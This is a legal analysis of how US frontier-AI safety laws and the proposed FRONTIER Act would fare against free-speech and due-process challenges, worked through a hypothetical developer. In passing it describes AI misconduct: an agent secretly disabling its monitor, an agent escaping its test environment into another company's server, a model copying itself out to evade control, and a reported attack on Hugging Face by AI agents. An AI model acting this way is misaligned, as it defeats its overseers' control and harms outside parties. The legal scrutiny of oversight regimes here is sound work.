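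## Which safety duties would survive a speech challenge?

Most of the duties in the frontier laws would probably survive a speech challenge. A court would probably judge them one at a time, since it can strike down one provision and leave the others in force. The duty to publish a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments is the most vulnerable because it requires both facts and a judgment about the future. The duty to report incidents is the safest because the reports describe something that has already happened.

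None of the three laws prohibits developers from releasing a model that is too dangerous, although two earlier bills would have. Such a ban would restrict developers far more than a reporting requirement does, but it might be easier to defend under the First Amendment because it would not compel anyone to speak.

Larkfield, a hypothetical company, has $2 billion in annual revenue and has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, so all three laws apply to it. In 2028, when Illinois's audit duty will also be in force, Larkfield sues to get rid of as many duties as it can. The table gives a forecast for each duty, based on cases about other products.

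| Duty | Likely level of review | Likely result | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Intermediate | Mostly survives | Moderate |
| Publish a summary of risk assessments | Intermediate or strict | Test results survive, conclusions may not | Low |
| Send confidential assessments to the state | Unclear | Survives | Moderate |
| Report an incident | Rational basis or intermediate | Survives | High |
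| Submit to an outside audit | Rational basis for the audit, intermediate for publishing it | Audit survives, publication probably does | Moderate |
| Withhold a dangerous model (not current law) | Rational basis or *O'Brien* | Probably survives | Low |

### Publishing a safety framework

Larkfield's lawyers would begin with *X Corp.*, in which the Ninth Circuit blocked California's requirement to report on content moderation. They would argue that the states have again chosen the topics and made a company take a position on each. Larkfield might have no settled view on how a model could get around human oversight, but it would have to form one and publish it.

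The state could cite the same case in reply. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, point out that the *X Corp.* judges suggested a law could require platforms to disclose their existing moderation policies. If Larkfield already has a safety policy, its framework mostly describes that policy to the public. Before Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the law firm Akerman similarly argued that the required disclosures describe a company's internal processes and outside events rather than state ideological positions.

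The word "existing" doesn't quite fit, however, because a company without a policy has to create one. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and the other two statutes use the same words. The state would therefore do better to defend two separate duties. Having a safety plan is business conduct, much like having a fire plan, and publishing the plan discloses a policy that the company now has.

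Larkfield would object that this reasoning would let a state get around *X Corp.* by ordering a social media company to adopt a policy on hate speech and then ordering it to publish the policy. The state would answer that it may regulate a company's safety procedures directly but may not tell a platform which lawful posts to remove. That answer works if the framework deals with things like securing a model's weights, but it is weaker if a court sees the framework as a policy about what a chatbot may tell people.

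Under the weakest clause, if Larkfield makes a material change to its framework, it has to publish "a justification for that modification". *X Corp.* treated a company's reasons for its policies as different in kind from the policies themselves. If Larkfield decided to tolerate a greater risk of cyberattacks because it thought earlier fears were exaggerated, it would have to defend that contested opinion in public. A court could strike down the justification clause and uphold the duty to publish the new framework.

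### Publishing a summary of risk assessments

Suppose Larkfield tests whether its model could help beginners make a biological weapon. Volunteers who use the model get 12 of 20 steps right in a planning exercise, and volunteers who use only a search engine get 9. Larkfield's scientists conclude that the model doesn't create a material risk of an attack that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Larkfield must summarize the assessment and the results in its transparency report.

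The scores resemble the emissions figures that the Ninth Circuit allowed in *Sanchez*. They are facts about the company's own product, and an outsider could reproduce them. The scientists' conclusion is closer to the climate-risk forecasts that the court blocked. No accepted method converts a three-step improvement into the probability of an attack, and experts could disagree about what the same scores mean. The conclusion also depends partly on what strangers might do with the model, and the court raised a similar objection to making companies report their suppliers' and customers' emissions.

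But the comparison with climate forecasts is imperfect because Larkfield doesn't have to predict what legislators will do or explain how the risk should shape its business strategy. It also chooses its own methods and thresholds, and it can report that it found no catastrophic risk.

The state could add that few people object to studying how to prevent mass deaths. The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, as LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records. Those votes are decent evidence that the topic doesn't divide the parties, but not that experts agree about the danger. In the glyphosate case, a scientific dispute was enough to take a cancer warning out of *Zauderer* review.

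Sokhansanj and Arnold also suspect that judges are warier of disclosures implying that a product is harmful than of those explaining how it works, though they don't claim this is a formal rule. If they are right, the state's case would be weaker, because people would read the summary mainly to learn whether the model is dangerous.

A court could reasonably apply intermediate scrutiny and uphold the whole summary. It could also apply strict scrutiny, and the state would then have to explain why it couldn't encourage voluntary summaries or test released models itself instead. As a compromise, the court could let the state require the scores and a description of the test, but not the conclusion. The statutes list assessments and their results separately, but "results" could mean either the scores or the conclusion, so the court would have to separate the two itself. On the view in Judge Bennett's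 partial dissent in *Sanchez*, even the scores might get more protection than commercial speech does.

The answer may also depend on where Larkfield sues. *Sanchez* binds federal trial judges in California but not those in New York or Illinois. The federal appeals court for New York has applied *Zauderer* to disclosures that had nothing to do with deception, and in 2009 it upheld a New York City rule requiring chain restaurants to post calorie counts. However, in *Entertainment Software Association v. Blagojevich* (2006), the appeals court for Illinois struck down a requirement to put an "18" sticker on sexually explicit video games because whether a game is sexually explicit is a matter of opinion.

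Because the three states require nearly the same summary, Larkfield would have to win in all of them before it could stop publishing one. But even unsuccessful lawsuits can disrupt a law. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at a group supporting California in the xAI appeal, told Transformer that repeated requests for injunctions could leave AI laws "pausing or possibly unpausing unpredictably".

### Sending confidential assessments to the state

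The state's best precedent for requiring the confidential summaries of risks from internal use is *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). The Federal Trade Commission had ordered a group of salt producers to stop fixing prices and later demanded detailed reports to check that they were obeying. The companies argued that the commission was searching for violations without evidence that any had occurred.

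The Supreme Court ruled for the commission. Justice Robert Jackson compared an agency to a grand jury, which can investigate just because it wants assurance that nobody is breaking the law. Even if the commission had acted out of "nothing more than official curiosity", he wrote, agencies may check that companies obey the law. A demand is valid if it falls within the agency's authority, is not too indefinite and seeks reasonably relevant information.

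Under that test, the state wouldn't need a specific finding of danger before asking Larkfield for information. But the salt producers were already under an order based on past violations, so Jackson's remark about curiosity went further than the case required. He was also addressing claims about unreasonable searches and due process, and the companies had not argued that the reports were compelled speech.

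Larkfield would rely on *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California required charities that raised money in the state to confidentially give the attorney general the names of their largest donors. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement 6–3. Chief Justice John Roberts applied "exacting scrutiny", under which a disclosure rule must have a substantial relation to an important government interest and be narrowly tailored to it, though it need not be the least restrictive rule. Only two other justices fully agreed with him about the test, but a majority agreed that California had failed it.

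California's rule was weak because the state collected donors' names from tens of thousands of charities and hardly used them. The trial judge had not found "a single, concrete instance" in which having the forms in advance helped an investigation, and Roberts concluded that the state mainly wanted the convenience of having them on file. California's promise to keep the forms secret was not enough to justify the rule. The state had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of them online, and Roberts wrote that disclosure to the government alone can discourage people from joining a cause.

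Larkfield could say that the AI laws have the same flaw, because the offices that receive its summaries can't restrict a model and so may just file them away. The state could answer that an emergency agency needs to know what might go wrong to prepare for it, and that it would be asking perhaps a dozen companies instead of tens of thousands of charities. Above all, the Court was protecting donors who feared threats and harassment for supporting a cause, while a summary of how Larkfield's model behaves doesn't expose anyone's political associations.

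Confidentiality helps the state because Larkfield doesn't have to criticize its own product in public or give its rivals a list of weaknesses. But the Ninth Circuit held in *NetChoice* that the First Amendment can apply even when a company speaks only to the government. Confidentiality also makes it harder for the state to defend the summaries as commercial speech, because customers and investors will never see them. The state would therefore have to justify them as ordinary supervision of a business, along the lines of *Morton Salt*, or show that they satisfy a stricter test.

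New York's promise of secrecy is also weaker than it looks. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) lets the state office share the summaries with other government bodies at its discretion, though the summaries stay exempt from public-records requests. The office may also consider new publication requirements when it writes rules. If it later made Larkfield publish the summaries, a court would have to treat them like the public risk reports.

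### Reporting an incident

Suppose one of Larkfield's AI agents, while doing routine work for the company, secretly turns off a program that monitors it. If the episode demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, Larkfield has to tell each state when it happened, what happened and why it qualifies as a critical safety incident.

Larkfield could argue that "materially increased" calls for a judgment, and that the report amounts to a confession. The first argument has some force for deceptive models but almost none for incidents in which someone has died or been injured. The second is weak because the privilege against self-incrimination protects only individuals, not corporations.

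The state could point out that governments have long made businesses report accidents. Federal rules give most employers eight hours to report a worker's death, and no agency first has to find that the workplace was dangerous. An incident report is also easier to justify than a quarterly summary, since officials already have a specific event to respond to. The state's case is stronger still when the incident poses an imminent risk to someone's life.

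A court would probably treat these reporting requirements as ordinary regulation, or apply intermediate scrutiny at most, and uphold them either way. If it had doubts about the deception category, it could read the law to cover only clear cases.

### Submitting to an outside audit

Only Illinois requires an audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to demonstrate that their processes work. It cites parallels in the European Union's Digital Services Act and a South Carolina law on online services for children.

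The audit raises a Fourth Amendment question as well as a speech question, because the auditor can read Larkfield's private records. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), hotels had to keep guest records and show them to any police officer who asked. Police could immediately arrest an owner who refused. The Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule 5–4 because owners had no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker before handing over the records. The hotels had not challenged the duty to keep the records.

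Illinois's rule is gentler in several ways. Under the General Assembly's text, Larkfield chooses and pays its own auditor, and it can make the auditor read documents on its premises without copying them. The auditor can't arrest anyone, and if Larkfield refuses, the attorney general has to go to court.

Larkfield could reply that the Fourth Amendment still applies when a state makes one private party examine another's records. It could also say that if it refused an auditor's demands, it would risk a penalty of up to $1 million before learning whether it had been right to refuse. *Patel* somewhat supports that complaint, but Illinois could easily fix this by letting a developer ask a judge to narrow the demands before any penalty can apply.

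The Court also recognizes an exception for closely regulated industries, which officials may sometimes inspect without warning. In *Patel* it listed only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. It left hotels out partly because nothing about running one "poses a clear and significant risk to the public welfare". Illinois might argue that training a frontier model poses such a risk, but AI developers have no long history of close regulation. The state would be safer defending the audit as a reasonable request for records, which doesn't require proof that the industry is dangerous.

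The speech problem arises after the audit, when Larkfield has to publish the results, which may include the auditor's recommendations for improvement. Larkfield could cite *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. Public Utilities Commission* (1986), in which the Supreme Court held that California couldn't make a utility include a consumer group's newsletter in its billing envelopes. Illinois could answer that the auditor is checking compliance, not campaigning against Larkfield, and that federal law has long required public companies to publish an independent auditor's report on their accounts.

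The comparison with accounting also shows why the result is uncertain. Accountants work from detailed shared standards, so their verdicts are close to facts. According to Akerman, the technology trade group TechNet complained that the Illinois bill would require "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The Computer and Communications Industry Association wanted the state to study whether the bill's audits were feasible before requiring them. If AI auditors still disagree widely in 2028 about how to judge a developer, their published conclusions will look more like opinions.

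The duty to hire an auditor and give it access to company records would probably survive as a regulation of conduct. The duty to publish the auditor's findings would probably also survive, under intermediate scrutiny, although a court might strike down a requirement to publish the auditor's recommendations.

### Withholding a dangerous model

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required safety plans and audits, and barred developers from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, critics had called its mandates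 heavy-handed.

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 similarly banned deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An amendment signed in March 2026 replaced that version with duties modeled on California's SB 53. It also reduced the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

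A duty to report leaves Larkfield free to release its model whatever the report says, but a duty to withhold the model could cost it the billions of dollars it spent on development. Larkfield would therefore have a strong reason to challenge a duty to withhold. It could no longer argue compelled speech, so it would have to argue that releasing a model is protected expression. If that argument failed, the state would need only a rational basis. If it succeeded, the state would have to satisfy at least *O'Brien*, which would be harder if the danger came from the content of the model's output.

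The timing of enforcement also matters, because if release counts as speech, an order blocking it in advance could be a prior restraint, whereas a fine afterward would not be.

The two kinds of duty also require different proof. To punish Larkfield for failing to report, a state has to show only that the report was missing or misleading, but to punish it for releasing a dangerous model, the state would have to prove that this particular model posed an unreasonable risk. A judge would then be making the specific finding of danger that the reporting duties don't require. Larkfield, however, would have had to decide whether to release the model long before that ruling.

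The current laws contain a small version of this duty, because the state can fine Larkfield for breaking a promise in its own framework to hold back a dangerous model. *Cohen v. Cowles Media Co.* (1991) helps the state. Two newspapers named a political operative as a source after promising not to. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment didn't shield them from liability, partly because any limit on what they could publish was "self-imposed". Larkfield could say that the state made it write a framework, but the company was still free to decide what to promise.

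### Safer drafting and what it costs

Legislators can lower the risk of losing in court, but most ways of doing so also make the law less useful for safety.

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to draft disclosure rules that elicit facts and not judgments. A rule could therefore require test results, such as Larkfield's scores of 12 and 9, instead of conclusions. But most readers wouldn't know whether a three-step improvement is alarming, and Larkfield could choose an easy test that its model was bound to pass. Requiring it to describe the test in detail would help specialists catch that, at little legal risk.

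The three states already let developers define their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. This helps the laws in court because a company doesn't have to adopt the state's view of a contested question, but it also lets a careless developer set its thresholds very high. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, argues that nothing in SB 53 prevents a company from announcing that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. The text does allow this, though a company that published such a policy might lose customers and would invite stricter laws.

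Moving the most speculative judgments into confidential reports would spare developers from publishing them, but independent researchers could no longer check those judgments, and a state office may lack the expertise to do so. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that California already has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An audit like Illinois's would replace some of the lost scrutiny.

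Sokhansanj and Arnold also suggest tying disclosures to products and how companies develop or use them, especially where the information helps customers choose. This would strengthen the argument that a report is commercial speech. But a law that covered only information customers need would miss models that a company uses only internally.

A legislature could also regulate conduct rather than speech, for example by setting minimum standards for testing a model and securing its weights. Such a law would carry the least First Amendment risk, and it could do more for safety than a report if the standards were good. But the state would have to know which tests work and keep the standards current as models change. The law would also be closer to SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed.

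## What does due process require before a duty binds a developer?

A state does not have to hold a hearing before a general law binds a developer. Due process usually requires a hearing when officials make a decision about a particular developer, such as whether to shut down its model, although in an emergency they may act first and hear the developer afterward. The frontier AI laws are general rules, so due process does not require a specific finding of danger before they apply. A developer could also argue that the definition of catastrophic risk is too vague to follow. That argument would probably fail against the laws as a whole, but it might protect a developer that the state penalized when it was unclear whether the definition applied.

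### General rules and individual decisions

The Fourteenth Amendment bars a state from depriving any person of life, liberty or property without due process of law, and courts treat corporations as persons. Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, could complain that the frontier laws cost it money because the state suspects its model is dangerous, and that it has had no chance to prove otherwise.

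The complaint appeals to an ordinary sense of fairness. If a city suspected one restaurant of having rats and ordered it to pay for weekly inspections, the owner should be able to show that the kitchen is clean. But the city wouldn't need to hear from every restaurant before requiring them all to record refrigerator temperatures. The Supreme Court explained the difference in two cases about property taxes in Denver.

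In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city had paved a street and divided the cost among the owners of nearby land. The owners could object in writing, but the city council never let them argue their case. The Court held that each owner had a right to support his objections "by argument however brief, and, if need be, by proof, however informal".

*Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915) arose after Colorado officials raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 percent. A landowner wanted a hearing, but the Court held that due process did not require one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that when a rule applies to "more than a few people", it is impracticable to give everyone a direct voice in making it. He reasoned that their political power over the rule-makers protects them instead. He distinguished *Londoner* because it involved a small number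 of people who were "exceptionally affected, in each case upon individual grounds".

The frontier laws look much more like the tax increase than the paving bill, because their duties apply to every company above the thresholds.

*Connecticut Department of Public Safety v. Doe* (2003) is even more useful to a state. Connecticut published a register of convicted sex offenders, and a man on it demanded a hearing to prove that he was not currently dangerous. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him. The law required everyone with a relevant conviction to be on the register, dangerous or not, so the hearing would have been about a fact that didn't matter. To argue that the law should depend on dangerousness, he had to challenge the rule itself.

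Larkfield is in a similar position. It can dispute whether it used more than 10²⁶ operations or earned more than $500 million, and it would get a full hearing on those facts if the attorney general sued for a penalty. But proving that its model is harmless wouldn't release it from the duty to assess. To avoid that duty, Larkfield would have to argue that the threshold is irrational or that the duty violates its freedom of speech.

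### A law for a handful of companies

Larkfield could answer that Holmes was writing about rules for "more than a few people", while the frontier laws may cover only a few companies. Representative Scott Franklin praised the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill with similar duties that he cosponsored, for "focusing only on the handful of companies" that build the most advanced models (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

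Larkfield could argue that if legislators had five known companies in mind, they effectively judged each one without hearing evidence. Holmes's appeal to political power is also weaker for such a small group. Denver's property owners could vote against officials who overtaxed them, but five companies don't have that voting power. They do have other kinds of influence, and their trade groups lobbied on the Illinois bill.

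The right to a hearing probably depends on whether a duty is based on a company's individual circumstances, not on how many companies it covers. *Londoner* required a hearing because the city had to decide how much to charge for each lot. In *United States v. Florida East Coast Railway* (1973), railroads wanted an oral hearing on new charges for holding on to other companies' freight cars. The Supreme Court refused, noting that the regulator had applied the charges across the industry without singling out any railroad because of its own circumstances. The Court was mainly interpreting federal statutes, but it relied on the distinction between the two Denver cases.

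The class of frontier developers is also open, because any company that crosses the computing threshold next year will have the same duties, and more companies will be able to cross it as computing gets cheaper. Even a law about one named person can be valid. In 1977 the Supreme Court upheld an act that put former President Richard Nixon's papers under government control, calling him "a legitimate class of one". The Constitution forbids a legislature to punish a named person without a trial, but a duty to write a safety report would be unlikely to count as punishment.

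Larkfield would have a better argument if an official could add companies to the list one at a time, or if the legislature had drawn the threshold around a single disfavored company. In either case, the government would be making something closer to an individual decision and calling it a general rule.

### Orders against one developer

An order to stop using a particular model plainly is an individual decision. To determine what procedure the developer should get, courts usually apply *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing a questionnaire and medical reports, without first giving him an oral hearing. The Supreme Court weighed three considerations:

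- **The private interest:** how much the person stands to lose.
- **The risk of error:** how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would help.
- **The government's interest:** what the government is trying to achieve, and what the extra safeguard would cost it.

Eldridge lost because doctors' written reports usually settled whether someone was disabled, and because he could have a full hearing later and recover his back payments if he won.

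Suppose officials ordered Larkfield to turn off the model that brings in its $2 billion a year. A 45-day halt would cost it about $250 million in revenue, and customers who left might not come back. The risk of error would be substantial, because tests for dangerous capabilities are new and the officials might have tested the model without its usual safeguards. A hearing could reveal such an error. Unless the danger was urgent, Larkfield would have a strong claim to a hearing before the order took effect.

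The Supreme Court has long allowed the government to act before holding a hearing in an emergency. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), city inspectors wanted to seize and destroy 47 barrels of poultry that they believed had gone bad. The storage company wanted a hearing first and pointed out that the poultry would keep in cold storage. The Court sided with the city because people might eat the poultry in the meantime. The owner could sue afterward, and the inspectors would have to pay if the food had been good.

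*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981) applied the same principle to a continuing business. A federal law let inspectors immediately stop a surface mine that created an imminent danger to the public. The Court upheld it, partly because the law defined the danger fairly precisely and a mine operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days. Imminent danger can therefore justify postponing a hearing that due process would otherwise require before a shutdown.

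### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

None of the three state laws gives an official this power, but the July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give it to the secretary of commerce. The secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order would work like this:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination that the model presents such a risk. The developer gets notice and a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
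2. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary must hold the hearing and reach a decision within 30 days of the request.
3. At the hearing, the secretary must share the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The secretary may choose the hearing officer.
4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the restriction, the secretary must issue a final order with a written finding and its factual basis. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.
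5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., which may set it aside if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

The secretary must consult a new under secretary for AI security but doesn't need that official's agreement. A company that disobeys an order faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a person who willfully disobeys could go to prison for up to 10 years.

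Most of this procedure would probably satisfy *Mathews* and *Hodel*. The 45-day limit is shorter than the wait of up to 90 days for a decision that the Supreme Court accepted for a suspended bank president in *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988). But a grand jury had already indicted him, so an independent body had found some reason to suspect him. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary would both issue the order and decide whether it was justified.

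The limits on court review are harder to defend. No court could review a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one, except to hear a claim that the emergency power itself is unconstitutional. If the secretary mistakenly shut down Larkfield's model and let the order lapse after 45 days, there would be no final order, and Larkfield might never get a judge to review the mistake. The Court in *North American Cold Storage* relied on the owner's right to sue afterward. Congress could fix this by allowing suits after a provisional order lapses.

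The bill also defines the emergency loosely. An imminent catastrophic risk is "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which describes when the risk exists, not when the catastrophe would happen. As in SB 53, the definition of catastrophic risk sets no minimum probability or time limit. If a model might help someone build a weapon three years from now, the risk is arguably "present" today, so the word "imminent" barely narrows the definition.

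A court would probably resist that reading, since it would make "imminent" nearly meaningless and let the secretary halt any model with a catastrophic risk. The mining law in *Hodel* has a better definition, under which a danger is imminent if a condition could reasonably be expected to cause substantial physical harm before anyone could correct it. That ties imminence to the reason for skipping a hearing, which is that there isn't time for one.

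### The bill's routine duties and its prospects

The bill's routine duties don't depend on any finding of danger. Companies above the computing threshold would have to publish transparency reports and report safety incidents within 72 hours. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to publish a safety framework, hire an auditor every year and send the government quarterly summaries of risks from internal use. By contrast, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes imminent catastrophic risk as the "predicate" for emergency orders and for certain referrals to the secretary.

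One requirement is harder to classify. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed private organization to judge, at least every six months, whether their safeguards are adequate. The standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. That judgment is about one company and could hurt its reputation, but the judgment alone would not stop the model. If the organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary would decide what to do.

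The under secretary could also order an extra assessment of one of these companies at any time. This would be an individual decision, so *Mathews* would apply, but the company would lose much less than it would in a shutdown. A short explanation and a chance to object in writing would probably be enough.

The bill has not become law. According to Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, it was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, and its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November. Trahan released an outline of a revised version on November 19, but not the full text, Broadband Breakfast reported ten days later. Lau and colleagues note that the revision would add disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. The emergency power could also change. The bill will expire if it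 isn't passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and Democrats will then control both chambers.

### The lawsuit to freeze AI development

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco state court (Nagle 2026, *Just the Docs*). According to Nagle, they want the court to immediately bar the companies from building or releasing any system more capable than their current best, and to stop AI systems from directing AI research on their own. No current frontier law provides for such a halt.

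The suit makes a single claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful or unfair business practices. The plaintiffs argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which in California means a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares. They point to past incidents and possible future harm, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

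The plaintiffs must first show that they lost money or property, which this law requires of any private party that sues. They claim that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The California Supreme Court accepted a similar loss in a 2023 case brought by a doctors' association, so the plaintiffs may be able to meet this requirement.

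The harder task is proving danger. The complaint cites the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026), it also relies on a California law that stops a developer from arguing in its defense that its AI acted autonomously. That law would help the plaintiffs hold OpenAI responsible for what its agents did. But a court orders a halt to prevent future harm, so it would also want evidence that serious harm is likely to happen again.

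The companies' own warnings are of limited help to the plaintiffs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said last year that there was a 1 in 4 chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", according to ABC News, but he was talking about AI as a whole. A judge would have to ask what Anthropic's next model is likely to do, and ask the same about each of the other four companies separately, because an attack by OpenAI's agents is weak evidence that Meta's next model would carry one out.

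Before issuing a temporary order, a California judge weighs how likely the plaintiffs are to win at trial against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. The enormous potential harm could therefore count for a lot, but the plaintiffs would still need evidence that they have a reasonable case. The companies could also argue that California's legislature considered these dangers and chose to require reports, so a judge should not impose a freeze instead.

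In two other disputes, states have asked courts for narrower orders against OpenAI alone. Florida asked a judge in September to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight states sued in October to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. Hindustan Times reported that Florida's request was still pending in mid-November.

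All of these plaintiffs must persuade a judge before a developer has to stop anything. This burden is much heavier than the one California bears when it requires a report under SB 53, and it should be, since a mistaken freeze could cost the companies billions of dollars. The requested freeze would also be hard to obey. If a new model were better than the old one at mathematics but worse at hacking, the company would have to guess whether the judge considered it "more capable".

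### Is the definition of catastrophic risk too vague?

Developers could make a similar complaint about the frontier laws. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court said that a law is too vague if it doesn't give people of ordinary intelligence fair notice of what it requires, or if it has so few standards that officials can enforce it arbitrarily. The Federal Communications Commission had found brief swearing and nudity on television indecent under a stricter policy that it announced only after the broadcasts. It fined ABC and its affiliated stations nearly $1.24 million. The Court threw out the commission's orders because the broadcasters didn't have fair notice.

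How clear a law must be to satisfy due process depends on what it regulates and how it punishes violations. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a shop that sold pipes and rolling papers challenged an Illinois village's rule requiring a license to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. The Supreme Court upheld the rule. It said courts tolerate more vagueness in economic regulation, because businesses can study a law in advance and ask officials what it means. Courts also allow more vagueness when the penalties are civil or the law punishes only knowing violations, but they require more clarity when a law might interfere with speech.

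The frontier laws regulate large companies with many lawyers and impose civil penalties, which points toward a lenient test. But the laws also require speech, so a developer would argue for a stricter one. The table goes through SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

| Phrase | Fairly clear | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| "foreseeable and material risk" | Excludes dangers nobody could have anticipated | How unlikely a disaster can be before the risk stops being material |
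| "materially contribute" | The model need not be the only cause | How much help counts if a criminal also used textbooks and accomplices |
| More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | The numbers | How to estimate them for a disaster that hasn't happened |
| "single incident" | One release of a poison gas | Malicious software that spreads among companies for weeks |
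| "expert-level assistance" with a weapon | Solving problems that had stopped trained chemists | Advice that a good graduate student could give |
| "no meaningful human oversight" | An agent working alone overnight | A person who approves every step without reading it |
| "evading the control" of its developer or user | A model copying itself to an outside server | A model that takes a few extra seconds to obey an order to stop |

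The word "material" is the hardest to interpret. In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), a securities case, the Supreme Court held that whether a possible future event is material depends on both its probability and its size. If a court borrowed that approach, even a very small chance of a disaster might be material, because the definition covers only large disasters.

Still, some cases are clear. Suppose Larkfield tests its model with all safeguards on and finds that it can guide beginners through making and releasing a nerve agent, using instructions they couldn't find anywhere else. Most of the volunteers in the test complete a harmless version of the process. No reasonable lawyer would tell Larkfield that this was outside the definition.

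Suppose Larkfield's coding agent escapes its test environment once in every 500 runs and enters another company's server, where it reads a few files and stops. One engineer thinks the worst likely result is a few thousand dollars in cleanup costs. Another points out that customers will run the agent millions of times, and that one escape could shut down a payment network. The first engineer could reasonably say there is no material risk of a $1 billion loss, and the second could reasonably say there is.

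Under *Hoffman Estates*, a challenger who attacks a whole law as vague must show that it is vague in all its applications, at least if the law doesn't restrict protected speech. One clear case might therefore be enough to defeat the challenge. The Supreme Court weakened this rule in *Johnson v. United States* (2015), holding that a law can be too vague even if it obviously covers some conduct.

*Johnson* struck down part of a criminal sentencing law that covered crimes posing a "serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had to imagine the ordinary version of a crime and guess how risky it was. But the Court said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what someone actually did. California could argue that Larkfield assesses a real model using real test results. Larkfield could reply that it also has to imagine what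 unknown criminals might do with the model, which brings back some of the guesswork. California's argument is stronger, since engineers and insurers regularly estimate how strangers might misuse a product.

### Unknown risks and self-written frameworks

Larkfield might object more broadly that the laws make it guess at risks nobody understands and then punish it for guessing wrong. If its agent did shut down a payment network, the danger would look foreseeable in hindsight, and an attorney general could claim that Larkfield should have assessed it.

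The state answers that SB 53 lets a large developer set its own tests and thresholds. Larkfield's framework could promise to test every new agent 10,000 times and to treat more than five escapes as a potentially catastrophic capability. A judge could then check whether Larkfield ran the test and counted the escapes, which is much easier than deciding whether a risk was material. If an agent escaped once in every 500 runs, Larkfield should expect about 20 escapes in the test and would have to follow whatever procedure it had promised.

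The law also doesn't penalize every wrong prediction. Larkfield has to assess the risk and summarize the result, and the ban on misleading statements has an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. If Larkfield honestly reported the escapes and explained why it thought a $1 billion loss was unlikely, California would struggle to win a penalty by arguing that the second engineer was right.

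This answer works less well for incident reports, because a framework can't change the law's definition of an incident. If a model deceives its developer, the company has to decide before the deadline whether the episode demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". A smaller frontier developer has to make the same decision, though the law doesn't require it to have a framework. A company that is unsure can file a report with little downside, since the reports are exempt from public-records laws. That would protect the company, but it could also overwhelm officials with trivial reports.

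It is also unclear how much detail a framework needs. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, and an attorney general could decide that two pages were too few. xAI made much the same complaint about California's training-data law but did not persuade the trial judge.

*Fox* may be a company's best protection against arbitrary enforcement. If California imposed its first SB 53 penalty on Larkfield for failing to assess a kind of risk that no official, expert or competitor had previously treated as catastrophic, Larkfield could argue that it had no fair notice, even if the rest of the law was valid. California could largely avoid this problem by publishing examples of material and immaterial risks before it sues anyone.

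## Are the duties proportionate to an unproven danger?

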